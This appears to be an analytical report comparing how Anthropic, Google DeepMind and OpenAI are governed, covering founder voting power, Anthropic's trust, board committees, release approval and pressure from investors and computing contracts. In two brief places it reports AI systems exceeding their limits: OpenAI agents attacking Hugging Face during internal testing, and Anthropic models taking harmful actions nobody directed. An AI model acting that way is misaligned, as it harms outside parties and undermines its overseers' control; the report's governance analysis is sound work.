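Anthropic's founders can defeat a shareholder proposal even if every holder of Class A shares outside the founding group votes for it, because those holders have only about 38.7% of the vote. The founders could block a proposal that Anthropic publish an independent audit of its safety controls every year, or one that it cut safety testing to release models faster. Anthropic tells buyers of Class A shares in its prospectus that they generally cannot affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote".

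The founders therefore win this dispute unless they disagree among themselves. If no majority of them agrees on how to vote the Class F shares, those votes follow the split among Class A shares. Because there are seven founders, a yes-or-no vote can lack a majority only if someone abstains or a founder has left. The founders own about 22% of Class A, so the other shareholders would then usually decide the result.

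The need for a majority also limits the chief executive, since he and his sister have only two of the seven votes in Founder LLC. The Straits Times contrasts this with SpaceX, whose listing concentrated power in Elon Musk alone. The group is close-knit, though, because its members left OpenAI together and are all executives or senior staff of the company they control. Being there at the start doesn't seem to be enough for membership. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member of Founder LLC.

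Anthropic justifies the arrangement by describing its seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The arrangement has real benefits, since impatient investors cannot force a release and a rival cannot buy control. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays CNBC, reports that the prospectus also warns investors of drawbacks, including that directors will be harder to remove. The effect on internal oversight depends on what the founders want, because shareholders who worry about a future accident cannot make them accept an auditor.

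### The trust against the chief executive

The trustees can dismiss Dario Amodei only through the board, as NDTV Profit pointed out. If they concluded that he was hiding the results of a failed safety test, for example, they could go to the directors they elected and ask them to act. If those directors refused, the trustees could remove them and elect others. Four of the seven directors could then vote to dismiss him.

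If the other three directors support the chief executive, all four of the trust's directors must vote against him to outvote him. In early October 2026, the trust had only three directors because one seat was vacant. A vote of those three against the two Amodeis and Razavi would have ended in a tie, which the charter then in force allowed the chief executive to break. On matters of that kind, the trust was entitled to a majority but did not have one. It could correct this by electing a fourth director.

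With all its seats filled, the trust should win a direct confrontation with the chief executive. The founders cannot protect him through Class F, because they have no vote on the trust's directors. But they could keep him on the board as one of the other three directors, even if he lost his job as chief executive.

It is less certain that the trustees would learn of the problem in time. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), they have no authority over day-to-day management and strategy under the company's prospectus. They influence the company by choosing directors and giving advice. At least two of them, Shah and Fontaine, also run other organisations, so, like part-time directors, they depend on others for information.

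### Founders and employees against the trust

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who criticised OpenAI's restructuring, wrote on thezvi that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust. If he is right, the trustees are independent only as long as the founders and employees allow it.

The share classes described at the front of the prospectus do not support the claim as a general rule. The founders' 50.1% applies to general matters but not to the election of the trust's directors. Employees with Class E shares may vote only on "certain limited matters". So the trustees could remove a director even if the founders and every employee objected.

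Mowshowitz's claim is more plausible for a dispute over whether the trust should keep its powers. Popular AI describes Class E as a vote on "specified protections". Such a vote could make protected rules harder to weaken, because the founders would need the employees' consent. But the founders and employees could together change any protected rule that needed nobody else's approval, and Mowshowitz would be right if the trust's powers are among those rules. The summary of the share classes does not list the matters on which Class E votes, so it neither confirms nor excludes this.

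Anthropic has always intended shareholders to have some way to bypass the trust. In 2023 it described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent, with a threshold that rises as the trust gains power. Anthropic sensibly argued that people rarely get a new institution right at the first attempt, and that a badly designed trust might do harm if nobody could repair it. But the provisions also weaken the trust in the cases Anthropic created it for, because a decision to give up a very profitable model might unite founders, employees and investors against the trustees.

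*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch, made this objection well before the listing, arguing that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The charter in force in October 2026 partly answers this. loops found no clause in it that would let shareholders override the trust, and converting Class T into ordinary shares needed the trust's consent. He inferred that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

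Those details matter a great deal, as a hypothetical 75% threshold for changing the trust shows. If the rule counted the general vote, the founders would start with 61.3% and need less than 14 percentage points from others, which employees' and early investors' shares might well supply. If it counted only Class A shares, the founders would start with about 22% and need more than half of all Class A votes from other people. The trust therefore wins a dispute over who sits on the board. The founders could probably win a dispute over the trust's own existence with enough allies, but they may need many more than the employees.

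Mowshowitz adds that Class E votes are almost entirely in proportion to the shares employees have pledged to charity. This favours employees who would gain less personally from a higher share price, though their chosen charities would still benefit, much as the OpenAI Foundation does.

### The board's committees

The trust chose both members of the safety and risk committee, Narasimhan of Novartis and the former White House official Liddell, so neither owes his seat to the founders. Narasimhan comes from the drug industry, where a firm must prove a product is safe before selling it. Neither man is an AI researcher, so they will need expert staff to tell them whether an engineer's account of a safeguard is complete.

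Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of its directors. Companies with this status, which normally have a dominant shareholder, may opt out of some of the exchange's rules on independent directors. Anthropic uses the exemption to place Daniela Amodei, a senior manager and the board's chair, on its nominating and corporate governance committee, which would otherwise have only independent members. The trust's power to elect directors was meant to keep the board independent of management, but it has also allowed a manager to join the committee that normally proposes directors.

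This probably has little effect on who becomes a director, because the trust chooses the majority of the board and the founders' votes decide the rest. It may have more effect on committee membership, since a nominating committee often recommends which directors should sit on the other committees. If Anthropic's does so, the company's president has a say in who examines management's work on safety.

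The exemption does not cover the audit committee. Nasdaq requires at least three independent directors on it after a transition period. Only four people on Anthropic's board in October were not executives, and two of them made up the safety and risk committee. Unless new directors join, at least one person will have to serve on both committees. That could help, because the shared member could take a finding about a failed safeguard directly from one committee to the other. At OpenAI, the finding would have to pass from the company's board to the Foundation's. But the overlap helps only if someone at Anthropic audits the safeguards and reports to the audit committee, which stock exchange rules do not guarantee.

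Unlike the trustees, the directors can have a financial interest in Anthropic. Financial Express reports that Hastings, the lead independent director, holds 9,410 shares, worth about $700,000 at the offered prices. A charitable fund he set up has expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more. The $700,000 is trivial for a billionaire, but when Anthropic argued for the trust, it listed payment in shares among the things that tie directors to shareholders' interests.

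### Objections to the trustees

Anthropic's board, which included founders, chose the first trustees. Critics can fairly object that management helped to select its own supervisors. Anthropic replies that it searched for a year and that trustees have since elected their successors. Only one of the original five remains, which gives this reply some weight. But because each group of trustees has chosen the next, and no outside body such as a court or a scientific academy appoints any of them, the first selection may still influence the trust's outlook.

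Mowshowitz has a different complaint, that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The prospectus lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, but none of the four members in October had built a career in it. The original trustees included Christiano, an alignment researcher. After he left, the trust had no obvious person to notice if a reassuring report omitted the most important test.

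Anthropic can answer that the trustees' main task is to choose good directors, which takes judgment about people and institutions more than technical skill. Its idea of catastrophic risk also includes economic disruption and threats to national security, which Bernanke and Fontaine know more about than most AI researchers do. This is a persuasive defence of each appointment but a weaker defence of the group as a whole, because one of the five seats was empty and could have gone to a specialist.

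Expertise matters more because the trust has a role in Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under it, the trustees receive briefings and have a role in the external review of risk reports, the company's assessments of the dangers its models pose. The outside reviewers give the trustees a source of information other than management. But reviewers might find a report's reasoning sound without learning that engineers have since loosened a filter it describes.

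Anthropic's accounts of the trust and its shares also leave open who must approve the release of a dangerous model. In 2023 it wrote that it expected the board to make "the decisions of consequence", and gave deploying a model as an example of what directors may weigh, but this does not require every such release to come before the board. OpenAI's agreement with California, by contrast, names a committee that can halt a release. Not requiring board approval may suit Anthropic, since a full board cannot examine every small update. But if its management released a model against the safety committee's advice, the trustees' main remedy would be to replace the directors afterwards.

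## Google DeepMind: an AGI laboratory inside an ordinary corporation

Google DeepMind has no nonprofit or trust above it. It is part of Google, which belongs to Alphabet, and Alphabet's directors owe their duty to the corporation and its shareholders. DeepMind's founders tried for years to get a more independent structure and failed. The laboratory gave up its independence but gained a very profitable owner that already runs an internal audit department.

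### The case for an ordinary corporation

A laboratory that needs investors to pay for its next model has to keep them happy, but Alphabet can pay for much of its AI work from its other businesses. In 2025 its operations generated $164.7 billion in cash, and it invested $91.4 billion in data centres and other long-term assets, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), a data vendor's analysis of company filings. On those figures, Google DeepMind could delay a model for months without Alphabet having to ask investors for money. However, in June 2026 Alphabet proposed to raise $80 billion in equity to expand its AI infrastructure (Alphabet, 2026). It can issue Class C shares, which carry no votes, so new investors need not gain any say over the board.

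Alphabet also has a lot to lose from an accident. If a Gemini model helped someone commit a serious crime, lawsuits and lost customers could hurt businesses that have little to do with AGI. But those businesses give Alphabet a reason to hurry. Search brought in 56% of its revenue in 2025, and the company would lose some of that income if people took their questions to a rival's chatbot.

As a listed company, Alphabet already has controls that a younger company would have to build. Under the charter on Alphabet's *Audit Committee* page, three independent directors oversee the internal audit department's independence, performance and annual plan. The committee's chair meets the head of internal audit separately at least once a quarter. Some governance researchers advise large companies to extend internal audit to AI. The chief executive and chief financial officer must also certify the company's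 financial reports under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf. But these rules protect investors, so they cover a danger to other people only if it would also cost Alphabet money or break a law.

### DeepMind's attempts at independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up, in 2014. 9to5Google, citing the magazine *1843*, reported that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. The agreement prevented Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property unilaterally and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created". Nobody outside knew who sat on the board, although all three of DeepMind's founders were rumoured to be on it.

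If this account is right, the agreement went further in one respect than the structures at OpenAI and Anthropic, because it would have taken control of the technology away from the owner. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust work mainly by choosing directors. But DeepMind's ethics board would have gained that control only once DeepMind had built AGI, so someone would first have had to declare that AGI existed.

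DeepMind's managers later negotiated for a more independent structure. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal form used by nonprofits, according to Singh (2021), *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), which quotes the Wall Street Journal, reports that the founders thought a single corporate entity should not control such powerful AI. Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021. According to the forum post *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging*, Google reportedly told DeepMind that a nonprofit form made no sense after all the money Google had put in.

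OpenAI and Anthropic also needed large sums, but OpenAI had set up a nonprofit and Anthropic an early version of the trust before they took most of their investors' money. DeepMind had already sold itself to Google, so its founders had little bargaining power.

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder who runs the laboratory, told staff in 2021 that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. According to Fudzilla's *Google calls off DeepMind talks*, one member was DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, who had moved to Google by then. It is unclear what became of the 2014 agreement, but a board of Google executives could hardly keep AGI out of Google's sole control, as that agreement had promised.

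In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of the new Google DeepMind. The merger gave him authority over more of Google's AI research. It also made a later separation much harder, because the combined laboratory builds the models that Google uses in its main products.

### Who approves a release

Google DeepMind has two internal safety councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council checks research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles and advises the teams doing the work. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page lists Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a vice president, as the council's co-chairs. Shane Legg, a co-founder and the chief AGI scientist, leads the AGI Safety Council.

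Neither council appears to make the final decision on a release. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) says that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases". Other forums review the products that Google builds with those models. Google also has an AGI Futures Council, which brings together senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board. It is the only one of these bodies that Google describes as including Alphabet board members, but it only offers "perspectives and recommendations".

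Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) sets out the company's rules for dangerous models. It defines Critical Capability Levels, thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, a documented argument that they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Google DeepMind now reviews safety cases before large internal rollouts at some levels, as well as before outside release. The internal review is a strength because models can cause harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during internal testing.

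ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by a service that tracks companies' terms, adds that a designated internal body must approve the safety case before broad deployment. That body is presumably the Launch Review forum. A member of the Centre for the Governance of AI reviewed the April 2026 version of the framework in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026) and called its new governance section "thin". Google writes there that it has allocated responsibilities and set up procedures for escalating problems, but it does not specify who makes which decision, who can block a deployment or what happens when teams disagree.

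An outsider therefore cannot tell whether Legg's council could stop a release that the forum wanted, or whether Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could overrule the forum. OpenAI's documents conflict in places, but they at least name an advisory group, an executive and a board committee. The reviewer does welcome Google's apparent decision not to follow OpenAI and Anthropic in writing a separate framework for regulators. Google thus avoids the problem OpenAI has, where the enforceable document omits part of the internal process.

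In the three lines model, the safety councils and the Launch Review forum belong to the first two lines. They may challenge product teams effectively, but managers lead the councils, and Google does not describe any of these bodies as independent of senior management.

### What Alphabet's board oversees

Until October 2025, one committee of Alphabet's board handled both audit and compliance. Alphabet (2024) said that regular reports from that committee and from senior managers kept the board "deeply involved" in overseeing AI strategy. The board then assigned legal, policy, reputational and operational risks to a new Risk and Compliance Committee, while the Audit Committee remained responsible for the accounts, internal audit, and risks to finance, operations and infrastructure. Neither committee's charter refers to AI.

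Alphabet argues that this does not matter because AI affects many kinds of risk and broad charters let its committees adapt. In Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), the board writes that all its directors oversee AI strategy and that the new committee helps with AI risks "as needed". The argument has some merit, since AI is now central to Alphabet's business and, if one committee were dedicated to it, other directors might leave the subject to their colleagues.

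However, the new committee's charter excludes risks for which the full board provides "direct oversight". If the full board directly oversees AI, a strict reading would give the committee no responsibility for it. The committee probably discusses AI anyway. It can investigate matters brought to its attention, with access to all of Alphabet's records and employees, and can hire its own advisers. But neither charter expressly requires committee members to ask whether Gemini's safeguards work.

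The two committees have the same three members, Roger Ferguson, Marty Chávez and Robin Washington, and Ferguson chairs both. If internal auditors found a fault in an AI safeguard, the directors who oversee their work would also oversee compliance, so the finding would not have to pass between boards as it would at OpenAI. One weakness is that the Audit Committee's charter describes internal audit's reports as "reports to management", from which the committee reviews significant issues. The chair's quarterly meeting with the head of internal audit therefore matters, because the auditor can use it to raise anything that management has played down.

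### The founders' votes

Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control Alphabet through Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. In April 2026 Page had 27.4% of the vote and Brin 25.3%, or 52.7% together, though their Class B shares were about 6% of all Alphabet shares. Seven of the ten directors are independent, but shareholders elect the whole board every year and can remove directors without cause, so Page and Brin can replace every director if they agree.

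Together, Page and Brin could protect a cautious Hassabis from impatient investors, or install directors who would tell him to move faster. If they disagreed, the other shareholders' votes would decide. Anthropic's founders don't have this power, because the trust chooses most of their board.

### A mission without a legal purpose

Alphabet's governance structure is "designed to promote long-term shareholder value creation", according to its proxy statement. Google DeepMind's mission to benefit humanity has no comparable legal standing. As in any ordinary corporation, Alphabet's directors may still delay a release to protect the company, and courts usually defer to their business judgment.

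The difference appears when a danger would not hurt Alphabet's business. If tests showed that a new model might contribute to deaths abroad that nobody could ever trace to Google, Alphabet's directors would struggle to explain how a delay served shareholders, even in the long run. Anthropic's directors could justify the delay by their company's public benefit purpose, and OpenAI's would have to ignore shareholders' financial interests altogether. Few real cases are this clear, since companies can rarely be sure they will escape blame.

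A mission without legal force is also easy to change. In its accounts for 2021, DeepMind (2022) gave its mission as "to solve intelligence to advance science and benefit humanity". The current version omits science and adds "responsibly". The change may be harmless, but OpenAI could not reword its mission without the Foundation's written approval and notice to California's attorney general. Google DeepMind has no outside body with a similar role.

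### Shareholder proposals on AI oversight

Some shareholders have tried to give a board committee explicit responsibility for AI. The Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *AI Principles and Board Oversight* (2024) sets out a proposal to add AI to the charter of what was then the Audit and Compliance Committee. The proposal's supporters found it unclear how the board resolved tensions between Google's AI Principles and its financial goals. PRI, a network of investors, recorded 7.40% support for the proposal. A year earlier, ICCR (2023), a coalition of faith-based investors, recorded 8.40% support for a proposal questioning the same committee's ability to oversee AI and other issues.

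In 2026 a Canadian church pension plan and other investors, acting through the shareholder group SHARE, again asked for a charter change that would have the Audit Committee oversee AI, including its effects on human rights. The old committee's duties had included "civil and human rights", as ICCR quotes its charter, but the board removed that wording in October 2025. SHARE (2026) argued that the lack of a clear mandate "diffuses accountability across the Board" and noted that Microsoft and Meta had assigned AI oversight to board committees.

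Alphabet's board opposed the proposal, and it failed by a wide margin, as did the other nine shareholder proposals that year. The last column of the table shows estimated support without Class B shares, assuming all of them voted against.

| Proposal | Year | Support | Estimated support without Class B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add AI to the audit committee's charter | 2024 | 7.40% | – |
| Add AI to the audit committee's charter | 2026 | 3.73% | 11.5% |
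| Assess ways to reduce AI misinformation | 2026 | 9.26% | 28.6% |
| Report on oversight of AI data use | 2026 | 12.21% | 37.6% |
| Give every share one vote | 2026 | 31.10% | 95.9% |

The charter proposal would have failed even without Page and Brin's votes, because only about one in nine of the other votes supported it. The same investors were willing to oppose the board, since they almost unanimously supported equal voting rights. They may have accepted the board's view that existing oversight was enough, or thought a line in a charter would change little. Proposals about specific harms have done better. An earlier proposal on targeted advertising, listed by PRI as *AI impact on Human Rights Assessment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, won 18.56%.

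The 2026 charter proposal criticizes changes that Alphabet's board made when it created the Risk and Compliance Committee. The proposal therefore cannot have led Alphabet to create the committee, although *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* suggests that it did.

### Does the mission need a guardian?

Lévesque observes that the leading AI companies all start from the idea that AI's effects on society are too important to leave to purely corporate incentives. DeepMind's founders evidently agreed, since they asked for a nonprofit structure. Yet nobody outside management has a specific duty to protect Google DeepMind's mission. Alphabet's directors supervise the managers, but on behalf of the corporation and its shareholders. The mission therefore depends largely on Hassabis and his colleagues. If they left or changed their minds, no trustee or nonprofit director could step in.

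Defenders of the corporate model can reply that duties and controls matter more than purposes. A board devoted to humanity will not stop a dangerous release if nobody tells it about the danger, and OpenAI's agreement with California does not require an internal audit team. Alphabet already has such a team, and one of its directors meets the team's head every quarter. Alphabet's board could add Gemini's safeguards to the team's annual plan without changing the company's legal form.

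This reply is persuasive about finding faults but less so about acting on them. Internal auditors usually check whether a company follows the rules and risk limits its leaders set. If those limits reflect only the cost to Alphabet, the auditors could truthfully report that every control works while people outside the company still face a serious risk.

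## The view that investors and costs override any company structure

Lévesque doubts that legal form makes much difference to what these companies do. The AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises the technology industry, published her comparison of Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. She writes that the companies organise themselves differently but "all ultimately move to the beat of the market". She argues that this is because training and running AI models takes so much capital that a developer has to keep raising money from investors who expect a return.

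She holds that the companies settle every conflict between mission and money in favour of money, so a few clear exceptions would refute her claim. Legal scholars have instead described a process in which a company gives up its social aims gradually and may resist for years.

### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to shed social commitments over time. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, sets out their reasoning. Suppose, for example, that a company's shares trade at $100, and a bidder who plans to raise profits by polluting a river offers $110. A shareholder might give up $10 per share to save the river if the decision were hers alone. But she owns too few shares to affect the result, so refusing would cost her money without saving the river. She therefore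 sells, as do thousands of others who would have preferred a clean river. Directors who expect such a bid may decide to pollute the river first, since higher profits protect them from a takeover. Hart and Zingales add that many boards wrongly believe they have a legal duty to maximise shareholder value.

The remedies they consider take power from scattered shareholders. They include special charter provisions, shares with unequal votes, and boards modelled on those of charitable foundations. Between them, OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted versions of all three.

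The law professor Roberto Tallarita was the first to apply this view to AI companies, shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Altman in November 2023. *Avoiding AI catastrophe is 'beyond corporate governance'* (Hinks, 2023) reports Tallarita's conclusion that corporate governance cannot "handle" the risk of an AI catastrophe and that governments will have to step in.

OpenAI and Anthropic were both private at the time, with no scattered shareholders and no hostile bidders, so Hart and Zingales's mechanism should not have affected them. The Harvard Law Review chapter offers a different mechanism based on "superstakeholders", its term for employees and suppliers who hold a share in future profits and provide something the company cannot do without. An employee on an ordinary salary has reason to dislike a risky strategy, because she gains little if it succeeds and may lose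 her job if it fails. Shares let her gain a lot if it succeeds. She also has more leverage than an outside investor, because the company can replace the investor's money more easily than her skills. On this account, AI companies "may have solved for the wrong variable" by guarding against shareholders while giving equity to people with more power over them.

### From costs to influence

The process starts when a developer needs more computing power than its sales can pay for. Investors supply the difference and, because they can refuse, they attach conditions. The developer also lacks the cash to pay scarce engineers in full, so it pays them partly in shares. It may also trade a stake in the company for computing power. A large part of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, for example, was probably credits for Microsoft's own cloud service. The board keeps all its powers under the charter, but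 if it uses them, the developer may now lose funding, staff or computing power.

OpenAI's history fits much of this view. A share sale in early 2023 valued the company at $29 billion, and another in early 2024 let employees sell at a valuation of $80 billion. When the board dismissed Altman between the two sales, some outside investors considered writing their OpenAI shares down to zero. The employees who threatened to resign therefore had a lot of money at stake, though they may also have been loyal to Altman. Microsoft also had leverage because OpenAI relied on its servers. Altman had told an interviewer that losing access to them would leave OpenAI's work "effectively paralyzed".

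The clearest case of a funding condition is the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in late 2024, which would have become debt if the company had kept its old structure. The investors could not vote out the nonprofit's directors, but OpenAI had large losses and could not easily have repaid them. They got an end to the cap on their profits, while the nonprofit kept the right to appoint the board after OpenAI's talks with two attorneys general. This supports the claim that investors tend to prevail where nobody with legal authority objects, which is narrower than Lévesque's claim.

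OpenAI still depends on outside money. Its 2025 costs were $34 billion against revenue of $13.07 billion, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an advisory newsletter from capefearadvisors that relays the journalist Ed Zitron's reporting. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, a major shareholder and OpenAI's largest supplier of computing power. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that OpenAI hurried in October 2026 to secure investors' commitments before Anthropic's listing.

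Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has reportedly given up its PBC status. If true, this shows how easily a controlling owner can drop the form. But without evidence that investors asked for the change, we can conclude little from it about their power.

### Anthropic's computing contracts

Anthropic has promised its suppliers very large sums, much of which it must pay even if it does not need the capacity. For example, it must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains that Anthropic must pay any shortfall and can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach. Amazon has also agreed to lend or otherwise provide up to $15 billion, in $5 billion instalments that Anthropic receives as it reaches targets for computing capacity. These terms reward growth, and Amazon obtained them without a vote, a board seat or a board observer.

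Published totals for all such contracts differ because they measure different things. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report from September 2026, gave a total of at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of which Anthropic could not cancel or had to pay regardless of use. A press estimate in October reached $807 billion, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns that this figure combines firm commitments with potential spending. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* counts $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, with about half due through 2030.

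Some of Anthropic's spending commitments are flexible. It agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with Musk's SpaceXAI, or about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. But CNA reported that Anthropic could cancel most of an earlier, smaller version of the deal with 90 days' notice.

Fixed payments make delay more expensive. A company that pays for computing as it uses it saves money when it slows down, but Anthropic would still owe Amazon the same minimum. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic links new models to customer usage and revenue in its prospectus, and tells investors that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. This strongly supports the view because Anthropic has itself called for the industry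 to slow down.

The cost of a delay is still smaller than the contracts suggest. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* quotes Anthropic's statement that customer demand "exceeds available compute". While that is true, Anthropic can use the capacity reserved for a delayed model to sell more access to its existing models.

Safety research competes for the same chips. Anthropic reported that in a sample week in July 2026, it devoted 6% of its computing power for AI research and development to safety. For the part of that work driven by AI, the share was 12%. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion of computing in the first half of the year. If 6% of that went to safety, it would have been worth about $360 million. This figure is rough because the week may not have been typical and the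 two categories of computing may not match.

Devoting a low share of computing to safety research is weak evidence that a company neglects it. Much safety work needs people more than chips, and Anthropic does not disclose its total spending on safety research. Internal audit needs very little computing. Even a hundred well-paid auditors would cost a tiny fraction of the nearly $9 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in six months. If a company decides not to audit its safeguards, the more likely financial reason is that an auditor's findings might delay a release.

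### Predictions for internal audit

If investors and costs decide what a company does, it should build the controls that people with money ask for and avoid those that only slow it down. The table applies this prediction to four kinds of control.

| Control | Who is likely to ask for it | Effect on releases | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of the accounts | Investors and the stock exchange | Hardly any | Strong |
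| Protection of customers' data | Business customers | Small | Strong |
| Security against theft of a model | Investors and managers | Can delay training | Strong, with some delays |
| Independent audit of safeguards against weapons misuse | People who might be harmed but have no contract with the company | Can stop a release | Weak, or limited to advice |

Anthropic's plans partly fit the last row. On thezvi, Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, whatever its rivals do, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. The check it accepts on its own therefore need not change its pace. Still, accepting the evaluators goes further than one would expect if investors and costs overrode any company structure, because evaluators mainly protect the public.

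How Anthropic responds to misuse could also test this view. Mint reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. On revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months, this would be between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Some of these customers are probably rival laboratories that use Claude's answers to train their own models, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to stop them. If the view is right, Anthropic will act against these laboratories sooner than against customers whose misuse harms only third parties.

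The controls in the last row could move up the table. A bank that already uses the three lines model might ask a supplier for similar assurance, and an insurer might refuse to cover harm from a model unless someone independent had checked its safeguards. Listing also gives investors a reason to care. The first risk in Anthropic's prospectus is that its models have taken harmful actions nobody directed. A serious failure could cost shareholders a lot of money, so they may want to know whether the company's account of its safeguards is accurate. But an audit built for them would probably concentrate on failures that threaten the share price and leave out harm to strangers that the company would never have to pay for.

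The Harvard Law Review chapter considers changing what the powerful groups want. A company could give employees more shares if it met safety goals, and fewer if accidents happened. Somebody would have to measure safety, and a board already drifting from the company's mission might choose easy goals, so the chapter suggests an outside referee such as Anthropic's trust. The trustees would need evidence about safeguards from sources besides management, which is a good reason to have internal auditors. But the auditors' findings would affect their colleagues' pay, which would put the auditors under pressure to be lenient. Such shares also usually take three years to pay out, while a danger might appear only much later.

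### Anthropic's cash and its stock market listing

Anthropic is the hardest case for this view to explain. By 30 June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and still held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to prospectus figures that thezvi reproduces. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the listing and a private sale of shares then brought in $107.3 billion. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that about $2 billion of this went to the founders, who sold more than 23 million shares. Adding the rest to the June balance gives roughly $237 billion, before fees and later spending.

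In this case the founders set the conditions and investors accepted them, paying more than the offered range for shares that give them little control. No bidder can buy the company against the founders' wishes, so the takeover threat in Hart and Zingales's theory hardly applies.

Fried and Reiter (2026) argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that this arrangement is dangerous because self-appointed individuals at both OpenAI and Anthropic can override investors and decide how much profit to give up for the sake of humanity. The title refers to the ice cream maker whose independent board clashed with its owner over political causes. As Governance Intelligence notes, this reverses the critics' usual worry about commercial drift. Fried and Reiter are right that the founders have this power, but that doesn't mean they will use it. At the listing price, the shares owned by Anthropic's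 seven founders were worth nearly $150 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

Anthropic's cash does not cover its computing contracts, so the pressure on it could have shifted from satisfying investors to earning enough revenue. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, more than twice Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue. By the end of October, revenue had grown to a rate of $81 billion a year.

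If revenue stays at $81 billion a year, Anthropic would take in about $340 billion by the end of 2030, which with its cash makes about $577 billion. About half of the commitments Mint counted, or $450 billion, fall due in that period, which would leave around $127 billion for salaries, sales costs and everything else. This estimate is rough because it projects one month's sales over four years and leaves out a further $150 billion to $175 billion in contracts without fixed amounts. Even so, Anthropic does not seem to need to release any particular model on time to pay its bills. It would be in much more trouble if existing customers left for a rival during a long delay.

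The share price may be a more immediate source of pressure. The Paypers reports that prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October, but lowered this to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances. The founders can outvote disappointed shareholders, but they cannot stop employees from comparing their wealth with what a competitor might offer. Employees used to learn the value of their shares only from occasional sales and funding rounds, but now they can see every day how investors react to a delay. Those who sell their shares will have less to lose from a delay, however.

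Suppliers also remain powerful. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom all bought shares in the private sale, so they fit the chapter's description of superstakeholders. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 through their cloud services. But long contracts can also protect a customer. Neither side can cancel the Broadcom leases unless the other defaults, so Broadcom could not threaten to withdraw its equipment over a safety decision. Anthropic also uses several suppliers, so it depends less on any one of them than OpenAI did on Microsoft in 2023.

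Anthropic has delayed training a powerful model over security concerns while it was struggling to meet demand, according to The Indian Express's *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. This appears to contradict Lévesque's claim that money always wins. She could answer that a stolen or uncontrolled model would have cost Anthropic money too. That may be true, but almost any caution can be explained as long-term self-interest, so if such explanations count, her claim could never be disproved. A fairer test would be whether a company accepts a costly delay to prevent harm that would fall only on outsiders.

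The example of Google DeepMind does not settle the matter either. If the need for outside capital were the main problem, Google DeepMind should be the most patient of the three companies, since Alphabet earns so much from its other businesses. But Alphabet's directors also answer to shareholders, so a hurried release there would still fit Lévesque's broader claim.

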